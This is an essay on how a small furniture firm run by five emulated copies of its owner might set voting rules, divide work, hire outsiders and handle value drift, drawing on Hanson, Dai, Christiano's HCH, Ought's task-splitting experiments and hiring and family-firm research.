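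Even a council of five needs a rule for ties, because one member may be absent, paused or deleted. Tossing a coin may be better than another week of argument. For decisions that are hard to reverse, the Anas might prefer to count a tie as a no. They could also ask an outsider to decide, since an outsider is less likely to share whatever mistake they are making. They can't safely wait until they are deadlocked to choose a tie-breaker, because by then each side will want one who is likely to favour it.

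The council also has to decide who can make more copies, who pays to run them, and whether they vote. A workable rule for Ana's firm might require everyone's consent to a new copy and have the copy share her maker's vote. After some years of calendar time, the others could agree to give her a full vote. The same rule should cover old saved states. If someone restarts the state from the scan, a sixth Ana will wake up believing that she owns the workshop, and she will have as good a claim as the other five to have been Ana.

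If Ana had settled these rules before the scan, every copy started from that state would remember agreeing to them. Because she didn't, the five have to make their own rules on Monday morning, and the sixth would wake up knowing nothing about them.

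## Dividing work among copies

A signing key and a register of orders can stop the five Anas from promising the same timber twice, but they still have to divide the work. Copy one can't negotiate with the hotel while inspecting a timber delivery by video, so she asks copy two to do the inspection. Economists call the difficulty that arises whenever one person does a job for another the principal-agent problem. The agent, who does the job, has her own aims and knows things that the principal, who assigned it, doesn't.

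### What copying removes from the problem

An agent can cheat a principal only if he wants to and can hide it. Suppose copy one hires an outside inspector and pays him by the hour. He finds in twenty minutes that a third of the boards are damp, then reads the newspaper until noon and charges for the whole morning. He couldn't have got away with this if copy one had been watching, and he wouldn't have wanted to do it if he had cared only about the firm.

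Copying narrows the gap in aims between the one who delegates and the one who does the work. Copy two wants sound chairs as much as copy one does, so she has no reason to approve damp boards. But she also has Ana's self-interested preferences. If Ana liked slow mornings, copy two may claim that a twenty-minute job took until noon, though copy one will know to suspect this because she likes slow mornings too.

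If copy two inspects the boards after the two have branched, copy one knows no more about them than if a stranger had inspected them. She can ask copy two and mostly believe the answer, but the explanation takes time for both of them.

### How large a firm of copies could grow

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that agents with the same values could run far larger organisations than people can. He imagines a company staffed entirely by artificial general intelligences (AGIs), roughly AIs that can do whatever a person can, all loyal to the chief executive.

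1. Many industries reward size, for instance because a large firm spreads its fixed costs over more sales.
2. The cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, so companies reach a certain size and then stop growing. (Five workers form ten pairs who can mislead or misunderstand each other, and fifty form 1,225.)
3. Almost all of this cost comes from people wanting different things. It includes supervision, audits, and deals that fall through because neither side will admit what it knows.
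4. Workers who share values would avoid these costs, so their firm could keep growing.

The lost deals are easiest to see with a monopoly. Suppose only one yard sells a rare walnut. Each board costs the yard $60, and it charges everyone $100. A board is worth $80 to Ana, so she doesn't buy one, and the two firms miss a combined gain of $20. She could explain this and offer $70, but then customers willing to pay $100 would make the same claim. If copies with a single aim ran both firms, the copy at the yard would ask the other what the board was worth, believe the answer and hand over the board. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run an entire economy.

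Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, replied to Dai that communication would still be difficult among people who shared values. In the large companies where he had worked, his trouble was understanding the company's big, complicated plan, rather than having different aims from the company. Dai answered that a firm with loyal staff could let each division run itself like a separate company, while a chief executive looked for the rare occasions when divisions would gain from working together. Shah became more convinced that conflicting aims are a bigger problem than the others.

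Dai himself remained less sure, because Hanson wrote in *Shulman On Superorgs* that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." Hanson mentioned "many other factors" without listing them, and Dai says he asked what they were and got no answer. One such factor has already affected the Anas, when two of them accepted large orders within ten minutes of each other and neither knew what the other had done.

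Hanson also points out that, in nature and history, loyalty and shared values are common within a single team or firm but much weaker across a nation or a species, even though larger groups would often gain a lot from them. This pattern is suggestive, but it may be weak evidence about copies, because the members of a nation never started out with the same mind.

Hanson's argument about specialisation applies to the Anas more directly. Shulman had suggested keeping values matched by running only short-lived copies of one central emulation. Hanson replies that copies who adapt to different tasks may have no way to merge what they have learned. The firm could use whichever single copy is best on average, but she may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. If Ana's firm ran five copies of the furniture maker, they would share the same aims, but none would do the tax return well.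 Dai notices the same trade-off. If a firm gives every task to the emulation who does it best, its emulations will have different values and need to coordinate. He therefore thinks that organisations of emulations probably couldn't grow as large as organisations of AGIs, since each copy of an AGI could probably specialise without its values changing.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about copied staff, though he says he isn't writing about emulations of people. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagines companies whose workers and managers are all AIs. Hiring and training severely limit firms today, and a company that could copy a good manager would avoid much of the delay they cause. The firm could likewise copy the Ana who has learned how to deal with hotels and have a second experienced account manager within minutes. But Patel also expects digital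 workers to merge, which emulations probably couldn't do.

### Working out who contributed what

Dai returned to these questions in a later forum debate about whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces. One participant thought a major difficulty for organisations is working out who contributed what, even when nobody is trying to take too much credit. Suppose the hotel places a second order with Ana's firm. It may have liked copy four's design, copy one's phone manner, or the low price that copy two's timber made possible. The Anas would want to know which, even if none of them cared about a bonus, so that they could do more of it.

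The same participant argued that prices would be useful even inside a group whose members all wanted the same thing. Each member can learn from a price how much something matters to the others, although economists usually explain prices by assuming that buyers and sellers have different aims. Someone else gave an example from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates had been spending hours every week negotiating what each of them could do, until they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they estimated the risk and paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. They had always trusted each other's honesty, but the charge still saved them a lot of argument because nobody had to persuade the others that an outing was worthwhile.

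Dai agreed that prices help people who trust each other, but he held that conflicting aims add a further problem, because each side then has a reason to misstate what something is worth to it, and some deals that would have benefited both never happen. He also doubted that existing organisations could show how hard it is to assign credit among unselfish people, since everyone in them has some reason to exaggerate their own part. The first participant answered that he had worked at start-ups where about twenty people seemed to share a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems.

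Both views could be right, since they disagree mainly about which drawback is larger. The account of the start-ups is one person's recollection. He admitted that people tend to claim credit by reflex, and copies of such people would do the same.

The Anas could easily get honest cost estimates from each other when only the firm's interests are involved. If copies two and four both need the van on Thursday, each can say what a delay would cost the business, and neither has much reason to exaggerate. They would each have a reason to exaggerate if they both wanted Thursday off for themselves.

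### A person who consults herself

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a man called Hugh who can delegate questions to a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. "HCH" is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, considers this arrangement the best available way to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, and he wants AI systems to approximate it. With emulations, an operator could run a finite version directly.

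*Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, describes a person who has fifteen minutes to answer a question and can give tasks to 100 copies of herself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes, but runs so fast that her answer seems to arrive immediately. If each of those copies can call on 100 more, the answer can draw on 10,101 quarter-hours of thought, which is more than a year of full-time work.

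Suppose Ana's operator starts copies from one saved state, lets each run for an hour, and asks the first whether the workshop can make the hotel's four hundred chairs within a year.

1. The first copy can't work this out in an hour. She asks a second copy how many hours the chairs will take, and a third how many hours the workshop has free.
2. The second copy splits her question again. She asks a fourth copy how long it takes to build a chair, and a fifth how long it takes to oil one.
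3. The fourth and fifth copies find the answers in the firm's job records, so they don't need to ask anybody else. They report 34 hours and 6 hours.
4. The second copy adds these together, multiplies by four hundred, and reports 16,000 hours.
5. The third copy finds that twelve joiners each spend 1,500 hours a year at the bench, and that the firm has promised 3,000 of those hours to other customers. She reports 15,000 hours.
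6. The first copy compares the totals and answers that the workshop would be 1,000 hours short.

A commenter under Christiano's post asked how the chain of questions stops. If every Hugh passes on his question unchanged, nobody does any work. Another commenter replied that it stops if each copy answers what he can and passes on only parts of a question too complicated for him. A copy can also report that he got nowhere. But copies in different branches can't see each other's work, so they might solve the same small problem thousands of times.

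The final answer can be wrong even if every copy does her own part well. Suppose the hotel's letter asks for lacquer, which takes ten hours a chair. The first copy has read the letter but doesn't know that anyone is looking up finishing times. The fifth copy looks up the time for oil because the second copy asked for it, and neither of them has seen the letter. The copies therefore use the wrong finishing time and don't realize that the workshop is 2,600 hours short.

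An engineer in the forum debate had often worked on teams of about ten people where everyone had to keep explaining things to each other until they all understood much of the same material. Otherwise nobody would have noticed that the best solution to a laser problem was to change an algorithm.

### Many short lives or one long one

Somebody asked Christiano what was the hardest problem that ten levels of copies could solve if each copy worked for one day and asked the level below ten questions. He guessed that they could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could refer each other to material without copying it out. That would take about 1.1 billion copies, doing three million years of work in total. The questioner pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

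Yudkowsky makes this objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), using the example of someone who knows only arithmetic at the start of the day and understands algebra by the end of it, when she stops running. The next copy of her would start from arithmetic again, however good the notes. Yudkowsky asks how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires a real understanding of calculus.

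The only way Yudkowsky could see for the copies to succeed was to follow written rules that together made up a clever program none of them understood. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about someone who follows instructions for answering questions in Chinese without knowing the language. If the copies worked like this, there would be little point in choosing a trustworthy person to copy, because Ana's concern for her customers can't protect them from a plan that none of her copies understands.

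Christiano accepted much of this in his replies, which Yudkowsky printed alongside the objections. He agreed that a group of copies wouldn't do better than one person who could think for as long as she liked, but he expected people to eventually reach good enough answers even if each had only a short time. He also agreed that well-meaning copies could put together something harmful without realising it, so the method would work only if it made the group more capable without causing this. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far anyone can split up thinking, and that they should test this on simple tasks where their predictions differed.

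The objection is weaker for emulations than for Christiano's plan. He wanted to train AI systems on examples of people working. Nobody could collect enough examples if each lasted a month, so the simulated people could work for only a day. Yudkowsky thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things". Ana's operator could let one copy spend a year learning calculus and then have the others ask her questions, but she would no longer be interchangeable with them.

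One participant in the forum debate described another weakness of a very large tree. Among a billion copies, a few will probably hit on an argument that is wrong but very persuasive. Because copies pass up whichever answers convince them, persuasive arguments get further up the tree than dull ones. This could happen even if every copy were honest. It might be worse with copies of Ana than with strangers, since an argument that fools one copy would probably fool the next.

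### What happened when people split tasks

Ought tried several ways of splitting problems between people. In one, described in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), 103 volunteer programmers worked in turn on maths puzzles that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each had ten minutes, then handed over notes and code to somebody who hadn't seen the puzzle. They spent about 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. The longest chain passed through 41 people and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in ten minutes. Goldhaber and Evans conclude that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than people working alone, but they didn't compare the two rigorously, and many puzzles attracted only a few players.

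One player wrote under their report that reading a ten-page document sometimes took the whole turn. Progress was easier when somebody had left a small, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The player compared this to returning to one's own abandoned project without good notes. A copy who takes over another copy's unfinished work would be in a similar position. A participant in the forum debate had predicted this kind of difficulty, saying it would be hard to explain an answer even to a copy of himself who didn't know it.

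Ought (2018) also had groups divide questions into a tree, as in HCH. In seven one-hour sessions, seven to ten people worked together, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from an American college entrance exam. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece. The groups needed at least one to two hours for questions that take one person five to ten minutes. The time limits made people frantic, and they hadn't settled on common habits, such as whether to use all their time or return what they didn't need. Ought tentatively concluded that splitting questions seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

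In a later experiment, Ought (2020) asked people to judge one step of an argument about a film review without seeing the whole review or the other steps. Experts who had read the reviews wrote arguments for 24 true claims and 25 false ones. With the best settings the researchers could find afterwards, the combined judgements accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, an overall accuracy of 69 per cent. The judges disagreed widely, and other settings lowered the accuracy to as little as 55 per cent. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The review called the characters "kids" and "brats", and the evidence that they were older was spread through the text, so no short quotation could show that the claim was false.

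The relay players were different people, who varied a lot in skill and couldn't rely on a stranger's code. Copies of one good programmer would be equally skilled and could read each other's shorthand. The operator could also wait until one player had learned to leave useful notes, then run the relay with copies of that player. But copies would still have to read ten pages of notes, and they couldn't use facts that nobody had passed on. If the programmer tended to overlook a certain kind of bug, all 41 copies might overlook it. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought later applied the approach to language models.

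### A copy for one day

A division of labour can also fail because a copy refuses her part. Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* tells the story of an emulated office worker who orders a temporary copy to help her meet a deadline. She goes to bed, wakes in a hotel room and joins a video call with the original, who explains that the woman in the hotel room is the temporary copy and asks her to write the first half of the report. The copy protests that she never wanted to be a copy.

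The permanent version offers the copy the more enjoyable half of the report and dinner with their favourite people. After that the copy will go to sleep and not wake up, and the permanent version will carry on with their life, with no memory of the copy's day. The copy thinks this may be death. Both of them want to meet the deadline, and neither doubts that the other can write the report. They are in conflict because only the permanent version will continue after that night. If the copy refuses to work, she will miss the dinner and spend the day in the hotel, but her night will end the same way, so the permanent version has very little left to threaten her with.

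So the permanent version makes the copy a better offer. The copy can finish the work and retire to a community of copies who run very slowly, or she can refuse and stay at normal speed, as something like an identical twin. If she refuses, neither of them may ever make a temporary copy again. This rule gives the copy a reason to cooperate if she expects to need temporary copies herself, and gives the original a reason to think carefully before making one.

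In Karnofsky's story, the worker signs up while only half listening to the company's explanation, but Karnofsky expects that most people would first rehearse such a conversation in their heads. Ana should rehearse it too, and order a one-day copy only if she would be willing to live the copy's day herself, because the copy will wake up remembering that she placed the order. Karnofsky wrote the story to show why someone might agree to such an arrangement, so it isn't evidence of how many people would.

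Whether or not ending the copy would be wrong, retiring her would at first be a cheap way to win her consent. If Ana made one such copy every working day and retired each to run at a thousandth of normal speed, a year's copies would cost about a quarter as much to run as one Ana at full speed. After four years, the retired copies would together cost about as much as a full-speed Ana.

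## Hiring and directing people who are not copies

Even a reluctant one-day copy of Ana wants the workshop to do well, but a joiner who answers the firm's advertisement may mainly want a wage and an employer who leaves him alone. The five Anas can't assume that he shares their aims, and they can't predict much of what he will do by asking what they would do in his place. They have to find out what he is good at, explain what they want, check his work and deal with his complaints.

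### Working out which skills are missing

The Anas will easily remember the jobs Ana always put off, such as the tax return, but they are less likely to notice a skill she never knew she lacked. If she always set prices by adding a third to her costs, and never wondered whether customers would pay more, all five copies will think the firm's pricing is fine.

People may also undervalue qualifications they managed without. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, the sociologist Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people who hired for leading American law firms, investment banks and consulting firms. Those who had earned high grades as students thought grades were a useful guide to applicants, while those with weaker grades tended to discount them. If Ana learned her trade at the bench, all five copies may dismiss a college certificate, and nobody on the council will be able to say from experience what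 college teaches.

The twenty employees, the firm's accountant and a few customers who went elsewhere would be better able than the Anas to judge what the firm does badly. The Anas might also need outside help to test applicants for a skill that no Ana has. They could write good questions for a joiner, but they would need an accountant to write and mark the questions for a bookkeeper.

### Choosing people

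*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares how well different hiring methods predict performance at work. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions and the interviewer rates the answers on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. A work sample is a piece of the job itself, such as cutting a joint. The last column below is a rough conversion that assumes scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

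| Method | Average correlation with performance | Correlation exceeded in about nine settings out of ten | Chance that someone who scores in the top half will perform in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

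Rivera's interviews suggest how an unstructured conversation may go wrong. She asked 120 interviewers to rank the qualities they looked for, and 72 put "fit" first. They mostly meant similarity to the firm's staff in hobbies, background and manner, and they often judged it by how much the applicant resembled them. The head of recruiting at a bank told Rivera, "You are basically hiring yourself." About four-fifths used some version of a test that asked whether they would enjoy being stuck in an airport with the applicant. A consultant who had been a college athlete ranked two athletes above applicants with higher grades and relevant experience.

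Fit came first for 30 of the 40 interviewers at law firms and 26 of the 40 at banks, but for only 16 of the 40 at consulting firms, even though consultants spend more time with clients and colleagues than new lawyers do. Consulting interviews include a business problem that takes 20 to 30 minutes to discuss, so interviewers have something else to judge. People hiring for a furniture workshop probably also use themselves as the standard, but the exact proportions may not apply to them, because Rivera studied elite employers whose applicants had mostly been to prestigious universities, and she couldn't sit in on the interviews.

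In an ordinary firm, interviewers who favour people like themselves favour different applicants, because the interviewers differ from one another. One banker in Rivera's study, who thought of himself as soft-spoken and unlike his colleagues, argued for a shy applicant when many colleagues wanted someone more like a fraternity member. The applicant got the job. If Ana finds shy people hard to read, so will everyone on a panel of five Anas, and nobody will argue for an applicant like him.

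Adding more Anas to an informal interview would therefore help very little. Suppose, using invented figures, that the copies' ratings of applicants correlate at 0.8 with each other, and that one Ana's ratings correlate at 0.19 with later performance. Averaging five copies' ratings raises the correlation with performance to only about 0.21, because the copies tend to make the same errors. Five strangers whose ratings correlate at 0.4 with each other would reach 0.26. A single Ana who conducted a structured interview of average quality would do better than either panel, at 0.42.

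But sharing one standard is an advantage when the copies see different applicants. Strangers who divide up a long list have to allow for some of them marking more harshly than others, whereas a seven from copy one means much the same as a seven from copy four, at least in the early months. So if twenty-five equally promising people apply, each of the five Anas could give a structured interview to five of them. On average, the top scorer would perform better than about 80 per cent of the applicants. If all five Anas interviewed the same five people instead, the top scorer would perform better than only about 70 per cent.

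The copies can also divide up the checks on one candidate. One Ana can call his last employer, another can call a customer whose stairs he built, and a third can watch him make a drawer over video. They should agree beforehand on what to ask and write down the answers before comparing notes. They will learn little from the drawer test if they are hiring an apprentice. Sackett and colleagues point out that work samples and knowledge tests don't suit beginners who will learn the job after they start.

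One standard also means that every applicant faces the same prejudice. A shy joiner who applies to five ordinary workshops may meet one owner who likes quiet people. If he applies for five jobs at Ana's, he will get much the same reception from whichever copy he meets. The firm may end up with twenty talkative employees even though none of the Anas meant to favour talkative people.

### Giving instructions and checking work

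The Anas can instruct each other in very few words, which could make them bad at instructing anyone else. If copy two tells copy four to finish a table properly, copy four knows that this includes oiling the underside, but a newly hired joiner has no reason to think so. Copy two can't find the gap by showing her instructions to another Ana, who will fill it in without noticing. She would do better to ask the joiner to explain the job back to her before he starts.

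With five managers and twenty employees, each Ana could look after four people, far fewer than one owner would have. She could watch by video as a new joiner makes his first few chairs, and correct him before he spoils much timber. Another Ana could also check the work, because she would know what the first was looking for. That helps most with faults Ana knows how to spot, so the firm should sometimes pay an outsider to inspect a few finished chairs.

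In the first weeks, an employee who asks any of the Anas how to fit a hinge will get the same answer, but their answers will gradually diverge as their experiences differ. After handling several customer complaints, copy two may want joiners to slow down, while copy four, who has been promising delivery dates, wants them to hurry. A joiner who gets both instructions on the same morning will be in trouble whichever he follows. To prevent this, the firm could have each employee take orders from only one Ana, and have the others send their instructions through her.

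Employees could also take advantage of the differences. Suppose each Ana would agree to a certain request, such as leaving early before a holiday, 30 per cent of the time, depending on her mood and how busy she is. If a joiner asks all five and their answers are independent, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will say yes. The copies can stop this by recording requests and agreeing to uphold each other's refusals unless something has changed. But then an employee who was refused unfairly has no one else to appeal to.

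### Complaints and promotion

An employee who thinks his manager has treated him badly usually wants to appeal to someone else. At Ana's firm, he can appeal only to another copy of Ana. Suppose copy two docks a joiner's pay for a mistake that he says was hers. Copy three doesn't know what happened, but copy two explains herself much as copy three would, so copy three finds her account easy to believe. If she decides that copy two acted out of spite, she also has to consider that she might have done the same. Even if copy three is fair, the joiner can't tell, and he may decide that complaining is pointless.

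He may also wonder whether he can ever be promoted. Family firms give some idea of how much this matters, since outsiders there also work under people who are close to each other. Columbia Business School's *Why high-potential non-family employees may hesitate* describes a study by Morten Bennedsen, Margarita Tsoutsoura and Daniel Wolfenzon, who matched employment records with scores on the Danish military draft's intelligence test. Employees of family firms scored 2.15 points lower on average than employees of other firms, and were 17 percentage points less likely to have finished high school. The gap in test scores was largest among top managers. The points are probably raw marks on the test, which has 70 questions (Tsoutsoura 2025), rather than IQ points, which average 100, because 2.15 is about 5 per cent of the average score.

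Bennedsen, Tsoutsoura and Wolfenzon also trained a program to predict employees' rank from their qualifications, using data from firms without a controlling family. According to ECGI's *Family firms and the employee talent gap*, relatives of the controlling family in family firms held higher positions than the program predicted, and unrelated employees held lower ones. Family firms also paid less for equally able staff. In an experiment, students at the University of Copenhagen rated invented job advertisements. On average they neither favoured nor avoided family firms, but high-achieving students were less willing to accept an offer from a firm that a family actively controlled, even when the pay and benefits were the same. ECGI's *How do family firms treat workers* reports that employees of Italian family firms get fewer promotions, and smaller rises when they are promoted.

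Ana's firm could have the same difficulty or worse. Many family firms have a few senior jobs open to outsiders, but the Anas hold every senior job in theirs and can fill any new one by making another copy. Ambitious outsiders might therefore not apply, and the council would never know whom it had missed.

### Hanson's case against relying on one clan

Hanson expects favouritism within a clan of copies to cause more trouble than favouritism within families does today. He bases this partly on history, which he reviews in the blog post *Beware Extended Family*.

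1. Members of a strong extended family trust each other and cooperate well, but they trust outsiders less and often feel little duty to treat them fairly.
2. In most farming societies, such families organised work, marriage, law and insurance. Their members could rely on help at home, but had good reason not to move away or give a job to a better-qualified stranger.
3. An industrial economy needs people to change jobs, move to cities and deal honestly with strangers. Countries became rich partly by weakening extended families, so they gave up some cooperation inside the family in exchange for flexibility and specialisation.
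4. Copies of one person have even stronger reasons than relatives to help each other, and so to favour each other.
5. Firms that want the best person in each job would therefore be wary of relying too much on one clan.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. In several of the studies Hanson quotes, countries with stronger family ties tend to be poorer. But poverty may also make people depend more on their relatives, particularly where the state gives them little help.

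Modern firms still favour relatives. The economist Matthew Staiger found that nearly a third of Americans work at the same firm as a parent before they turn 30, and earn almost 20 per cent more there than they otherwise would (Harvard Magazine, 2023). Passing on the top job seems to be rarer in larger firms. In *Nepotism and Labor-Market Spillovers Within the Firm*, Jenni (2026) estimates that only about 3 per cent of chief executive changes in medium-sized and large Swiss firms pass the job from father to child. He had no record of job titles, so he treated each firm's highest earner as its chief executive.

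The evidence on how family control affects a firm is mixed. The effect is hard to measure because struggling firms may be more likely to appoint a relative as chief executive. *Inside the Family Firm*, a study of Danish successions, avoids this problem by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. Firms are more likely to pass to a relative when that child is a boy, but the child's sex shouldn't otherwise affect how well the firm does. The study found that choosing a relative badly hurt performance. In another analysis, published on the research site EIX, firms that appointed a family member produced more patents over the next five years than firms that chose an outsider, and cut fewer jobs.

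Hanson's comparison of copies to relatives is also weaker for jobs the original does well, because a founder's son may lack the founder's ability but a copy of a good manager is just as good a manager. If the Anas need a sixth person to do what Ana already does well, the firm loses little by favouring a copy. Hanson's argument is much stronger for jobs unlike Ana's. If the firm needs a bookkeeper, the Anas could start another copy, trust her with the accounts and send her on a course. That would save them the trouble of hiring, but they might have an adequate bookkeeper for years when they could have had an excellent one.

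Hanson pictures large firms of emulations with narrowly defined jobs, and he does not expect copies of one person to run them. Team members would be of similar age but have different ways of thinking and sources of information. A clan would build trust with a firm by investing in it and having a reputation to lose. It would also try to keep its members from arguing or competing with each other. On this view, one Ana might work well in a team with copies of an accountant and a salesman, but five Anas running a small firm would be the sort of concentration that other firms try to avoid.

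In firms that mix clans, Hanson expects coalitions of clans to form and break up, each lobbying for its own people, at considerable cost. He also thinks favouritism would make experts less reliable. If the engineer who certifies a bridge is a copy of the one who designed it, the public learns very little from her approval. He expects employers to prefer the few clans they know well, so an able person from an obscure clan might be passed over even in a firm that had ended favouritism within clans.

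Better ways for strangers to trust each other would weaken the argument further. If anyone could check how a new hire had behaved in every previous job, the Anas would have less reason to prefer a copy, and the firm could trust the new hire without giving up any flexibility.

### When copies are the ones for hire

In 2015 DataPacRat, who later wrote about how copies of himself should make decisions together, wrote a story in which outsiders employ copies of one man. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* is set in 2040 and narrated by a copy of a man who died in 2028 and had his frozen brain scanned. The running copies, all called LoadBear, let anyone download the state from that scan and put new copies to work, provided the employer accepts certain terms.

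- A new copy may start out owing his employer for the cost of running him, but the debt must be reasonable and he must either have a fair chance of paying it off or go free.
- The employer must not torture him, and needs his consent to edit his mind or return him to an earlier state.
- He must be able to talk freely to at least one outside body from a list that includes the Government of Canada and a network run by other LoadBears.
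- If the employer no longer wants him, the recommended course is to pause him and store his current state.
- Other LoadBears are not responsible for his debts. If the employer tries to make them pay, he will consider himself free and the debt the employer's own.

The narrator gives two reasons why a LoadBear will keep his side of the bargain. The first is that his employer can slow him down or delete him. The second is that he wants at least one LoadBear to survive indefinitely, and this is more likely if people everywhere know that LoadBears keep their word.

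A shared reputation like this is very useful to an employer. By 2040 in the story, 2,387 LoadBears are running, and LoadBears have already taught classes, repaired cars and run a water plant. That record can help an employer judge whether a new one could learn such a job, without having to guess from an interview. The FAQ also warns that LoadBear prefers his own company and would need training before he led a group discussion. Ana's firm might hire one to answer the phone at night but shouldn't make him its sales manager. The record becomes less useful as a copy diverges, and it can't show how he will behave in a situation that no LoadBear has faced.

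It is less clear that each copy would protect the reputation. Suppose one LoadBear can steal $1,000 from his employer, and the news would cost every running copy a dollar in wages. The copies would lose $2,387 in total, but the thief would lose only a dollar, so he would steal if he cared only about himself. The arrangement depends on his also caring whether the line survives, and on somebody finding out. That is one reason for the rule about outside contact, since a copy who can't talk to anyone can't build a good name or report an employer who breaks the terms.

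The other LoadBears refuse to pay his debts because they can't control copying, since strangers start new LoadBears without asking. Other clans in the story tightly control copying and accept financial responsibility for every copy. An employer of a LoadBear therefore has to rely on the copies' good reputation and can't claim compensation from the rest of them. In his notes for the story, DataPacRat suggests that rival clans might lobby for laws requiring clans to pay their members' debts, to drive LoadBear out of business.

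The story is fiction, so it can't show that anyone would keep to such terms. The narrator himself doesn't expect an employer who is also an emulation to put a LoadBear's life before his own if he can't afford to run them both. But the outside contact would be just as useful to people who work for copies. The twenty employees at Ana's could reasonably ask for someone outside the council to take complaints to. The honest copies also have a reason to want someone independent to hear complaints early, because a joiner cheated by copy two will probably warn others about all five Anas.

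### Whether outsiders should join the council

The closest evidence on bringing outsiders into a council comes from public companies with a controlling family. A study Hanson quotes in *Beware Extended Family* found that the most valuable of these companies had independent directors who balanced the family members on the board. Companies where the founding family kept its ownership and relatively few directors were independent did significantly worse than companies without a controlling family. The study doesn't prove that independent directors caused the success, because good directors may prefer to join successful companies. But there are also other reasons to want an outsider on the council at Ana's. She would be less likely to make the Anas' mistakes, and her appointment would show staff that people other than Ana can rise.

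An outsider would also have her own aims. She might want the firm to grow faster so that she could ask for a larger salary. The Anas would have to explain to her many things that they understand without discussion. As owners, they might reasonably keep some decisions for themselves, such as whether to sell the workshop.

A single ordinary vote wouldn't give her much influence, because five Anas who agree can always outvote her. She would be more useful with the final say over a few matters in which the copies are poor judges of themselves. For example, she could decide employees' complaints against an Ana, and the firm could need her consent before giving a vacant post to a new copy. The Anas should not be able to dismiss her just for ruling against one of them.

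They should also choose her carefully. If all five interview the candidates and pick the one they like best, they may well appoint the one who thinks most like Ana. They could ask the staff to nominate candidates, then look for someone who has disagreed with an employer before and turned out to be right. The council should make the appointment before it hires many more people, while the newcomer can still easily change how the firm hires.

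## How copies' values and judgement change over time

The five women on Ana's council will be nearly identical in its first year. Ten years later, they will have learned different things and may want different things. Some of this change would be no loss, because Ana would also have changed if she had run the workshop herself for those ten years, and the firm would have suffered if she hadn't changed.

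### What counts as losing the original's judgement

Copy one chases unpaid invoices. By her third year she has learned which hotels pay late in winter, which is new information, and how to read a balance sheet, which is a new skill. Her values may also have changed, so that she cares more about getting the money on time than about keeping a customer's goodwill, which Ana put first. Her mind may have declined too, and she may lose track of a long contract that Ana could have followed.

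We can tell these changes apart by imagining that we explain to Ana, as she was on the day of the scan, everything copy one has learned since. If copy one refuses the hotel credit because of accounts Ana never saw, Ana would probably agree once she had seen them. She would also accept a new skill if she could see it work, as she accepts her accountant's. But if Ana knew all the facts and still objected to how copy one treats honest customers, copy one's values would have changed. A copy whose mind has declined may want the same things Ana wanted but be worse at getting them. New information can make a copy seem to have lost Ana's judgement, but the firm loses that judgement only when a copy's values change or her mind declines.

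This test is less clear when an argument changes a copy's mind. Suppose copy one is convinced that a firm owes more to its staff than to its customers. Ana never heard the argument, but it might have convinced her too. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a study of whether institutions could keep the same values for millions of years, counts new arguments among the ordinary reasons people's values change. It also says that a person's values are probably spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, rather than stored separately. If so, ten years of learning about bad debts could change copy one's values without her deciding to change them.

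### What would change the copies

Error-correcting codes could keep a file intact almost indefinitely, as Finnveden and colleagues explain, so computer storage would not be the main problem. But these codes only prevent mistakes in storing and running a program, and a copy who is running correctly still changes because she learns.

People's values also change with hunger, age and social pressure. Emulations might avoid some of this, because nobody has to simulate hunger or an ageing body. But the Anas would face pressures that Ana never did. Copy one spends her days with people who owe the firm money, and copy four with customers who admire her designs, so each may pick up the opinions of the people she talks to. If copy five keeps the signing key for six years, she may start to treat the others' consent as a formality, and they may resent having to ask. This would add to the gradual loss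 of goodwill that one forum writer expected when copies remember only their own sacrifices.

Other pressures would affect all five copies. Each gives orders to twenty employees who have good reasons not to argue. If that power makes Ana impatient, it will probably make every copy impatient. The copies also all work from a virtual desk and will never handle timber again. Because they can no longer feel whether a joint is tight, they may slowly come to care less about tight joints. If the emulation gets the brain's learning rules slightly wrong, that error will affect every copy.

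A council's values can also shift without any member changing hers. A participant in *Ideas wanted* pointed out that people decide among themselves what counts as sane, but not what is good at reproducing and gaining resources. Suppose the firm always makes new copies from whichever Ana has brought in the most orders. After a few rounds, most of the council will be keen saleswomen.

### How much people change

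Ana would probably underestimate how much her copies will change, if she is like the people in *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013). The psychologists surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them women who had volunteered through a television programme's website. In the largest study, 7,519 people answered a short personality questionnaire about themselves as they were, then answered it again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time. On average, people expected less change over the next decade than people ten years older remembered over the last one. A further 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, such as success and security, with the same result, though the gap was smaller among older people.

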